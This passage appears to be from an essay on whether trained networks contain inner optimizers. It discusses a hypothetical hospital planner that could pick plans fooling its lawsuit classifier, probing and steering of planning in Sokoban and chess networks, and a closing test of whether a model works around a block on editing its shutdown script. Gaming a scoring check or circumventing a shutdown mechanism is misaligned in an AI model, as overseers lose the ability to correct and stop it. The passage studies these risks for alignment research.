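Looking for an internal search seems more promising. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to follow its search objective in a new setting, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. If the engineers could read the objective, they might be able to predict whether the program would go to the blue door.

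### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope designed their hospital planner to challenge this expectation. It chooses a plan for an operation in three steps:

1. A language model proposes N plans.
2. A classifier, trained to recognize plans that lead to malpractice lawsuits, gives each one a score.
3. The program picks the plan with the lowest score.

The planner searches through options and compares them using an internal measure, so it is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. With N = 1,024, only about one proposal in 1,024 would score as well as the chosen plan, so the selection amounts to about 10 bits. Doubling N adds about one more bit.

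Those 10 bits measure how high the chosen plan ranks on the classifier's score among the plans the language model tends to propose. They don't show that the hospital will face fewer lawsuits, or that the planner would find other ways to avoid lawsuits in situations unlike its training cases. Belrose and Pope think that with a very large N the planner would find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to suggest blackmailing the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier learned which features distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the past, and other plans would fit those features better than blackmail.

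They admit that a real inner optimizer probably wouldn't work by one round of random sampling, but they think any other kind would have the same core dynamics, because it would still use an internal classifier's scores to select among computations. That conclusion seems hasty, because the way a system searches affects what it can find. Suppose the best plan requires 30 yes-or-no choices and the language model makes each at random. Only one plan in 2³⁰, about a billion, gets them all right, so a sample of 1,024 complete plans has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including it. If the program could reliably score each choice as it was made, it would need only 60 evaluations to find this plan, which is worth 30 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials, and this example shows why that matters.

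What the system scores matters even more. The classifier scores a plan by how closely it resembles earlier plans that went well, whereas a chess program scores the positions its moves would lead to. If the hospital's program predicted the consequences of each plan and scored those, blackmail might score well because it would work. The planner shows that a system can search with an explicit objective and still not pursue it coherently, but it doesn't show that every search is like this. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

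The engineers still have to find out whether they can point any search inside their model at a new target, and how far that search works outside the training cases. In the planner, they could replace the classifier with one that estimates cost, but the language model might never propose the cheapest safe operation. How far the search works outside the training cases depends on how the system generates and judges its options. Both questions are easier to study in a network that has learned to plan than in a hypothetical hospital.

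### Planning inside trained networks

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make the level impossible. Nobody had given the network an explicit model of the game's rules or a procedure for planning. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and acted on them.

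Bush and colleagues first trained probes to read two things from the network's activations for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, their readings usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some examples the network dropped a blocked route and built a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before playing, the network's plans improved.

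They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 for the player's route and 200 for a box's route. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on that route, and its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. These are the percentages of levels that the network then solved by the long route:

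| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns varied widely in how well they worked, and some redirected the network quite often, which the averages don't show. The probe's patterns still worked much more reliably, which is good evidence that the network uses these plans.

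The experiment provides less evidence about whether the search can be pointed at a new target. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the network still solved the level, so successful interventions changed its route but not the boxes' destinations. They give examples of the network planning in new settings, including levels with extra boxes and targets and levels where walls appear and disappear. They also found planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

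Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found 59 channels that store the planned path. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board, and a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Other parts of the network extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so the network can switch to another route.

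When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

Knowing the mechanism also helped them extend the network's range. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable. This is only one level, but the engineers need this sort of evidence because it connects how a search works with how far it reaches. Knowing the number of bits, or that the network counts as an "optimizer", would not have shown them which weights to change.

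*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such experiments can mislead because many methods of intervention push a network's activations outside their normal range. This can switch on hidden circuits that play no part in the network's ordinary behaviour but still produce the result the researcher expected. The problem especially concerns experiments that add patterns, as Bush and colleagues did. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced the risk in their erasing experiment by letting the network recompute each channel from the current board, which kept its activations closer to those in training.

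Results from chess show that a system can search successfully and then not use the answer. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone and reported that it represents future moves and that these representations influence its choice. They followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, so they avoided calling this search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) then found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

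Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined what happens to the results of this look-ahead. They read each of the network's layers as though it were the last, to see which move the network would have chosen at that layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move but the final layer gave another. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, almost half of which ended in checkmate, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

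The look-ahead was working normally in the forgotten puzzles. The part of the network that estimates who will win also rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of them. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often involving a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the late layers have a learned preference for safe play. When they steered the network against this preference, it recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. That supports their explanation, although a push towards aggressive moves would tend to favour checks and captures even if the explanation were wrong.

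An engineer who found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 positions. This supports Belrose and Pope's claim that finding an inner search isn't enough to predict what a system will do. It also counts against relying on behaviour alone, because the network's final moves didn't show that it had found the checkmates.

### One thing or several

The AI researcher Alex Turner finds it odd when people worry about "goal-directed optimizers", admit they aren't sure what these are, and then set out to deconfuse themselves. Someone who shared this doubt compared it to declaring that a dragon lives at a certain spot on a blank map and then classifying its possible subspecies. On this view, "optimizer" may just be a useful everyday concept, like "chair", and nobody has shown that it names one natural thing with a precise definition.

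A critic replied that AI agents already pursue goals in the ordinary sense, though perhaps rather stupidly, and that their goals are instructions in natural language. The critic agreed that clarifying goal-directed behaviour is much like clarifying what a chair is, but thought people might still gain from it, because it is strange to worry about something if one has no idea what it is, and less strange the more one knows about it.

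The four cases support Turner's doubt about the word "optimizer". If it named one natural thing, we would expect the features of optimizers to occur together, but the tree recovers from damage without comparing options, and the hospital planner compares options but doesn't reliably pursue its objective. The dragon comparison is less convincing when applied to the separate features, because researchers have found plans inside a network and changed them.

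The engineers can therefore drop the word "optimizing" and investigate each feature that matters for their shutdown script. They can block the command the model normally uses to edit the script and see whether it finds another. They can look in its activations for predictions of what each command would do, and check whether changing a prediction changes its choice. They can also give it a new task and see whether it stops working around the block. A model that works around the block whatever the task would worry them more than one that does so only when its instructions require it to edit the script.
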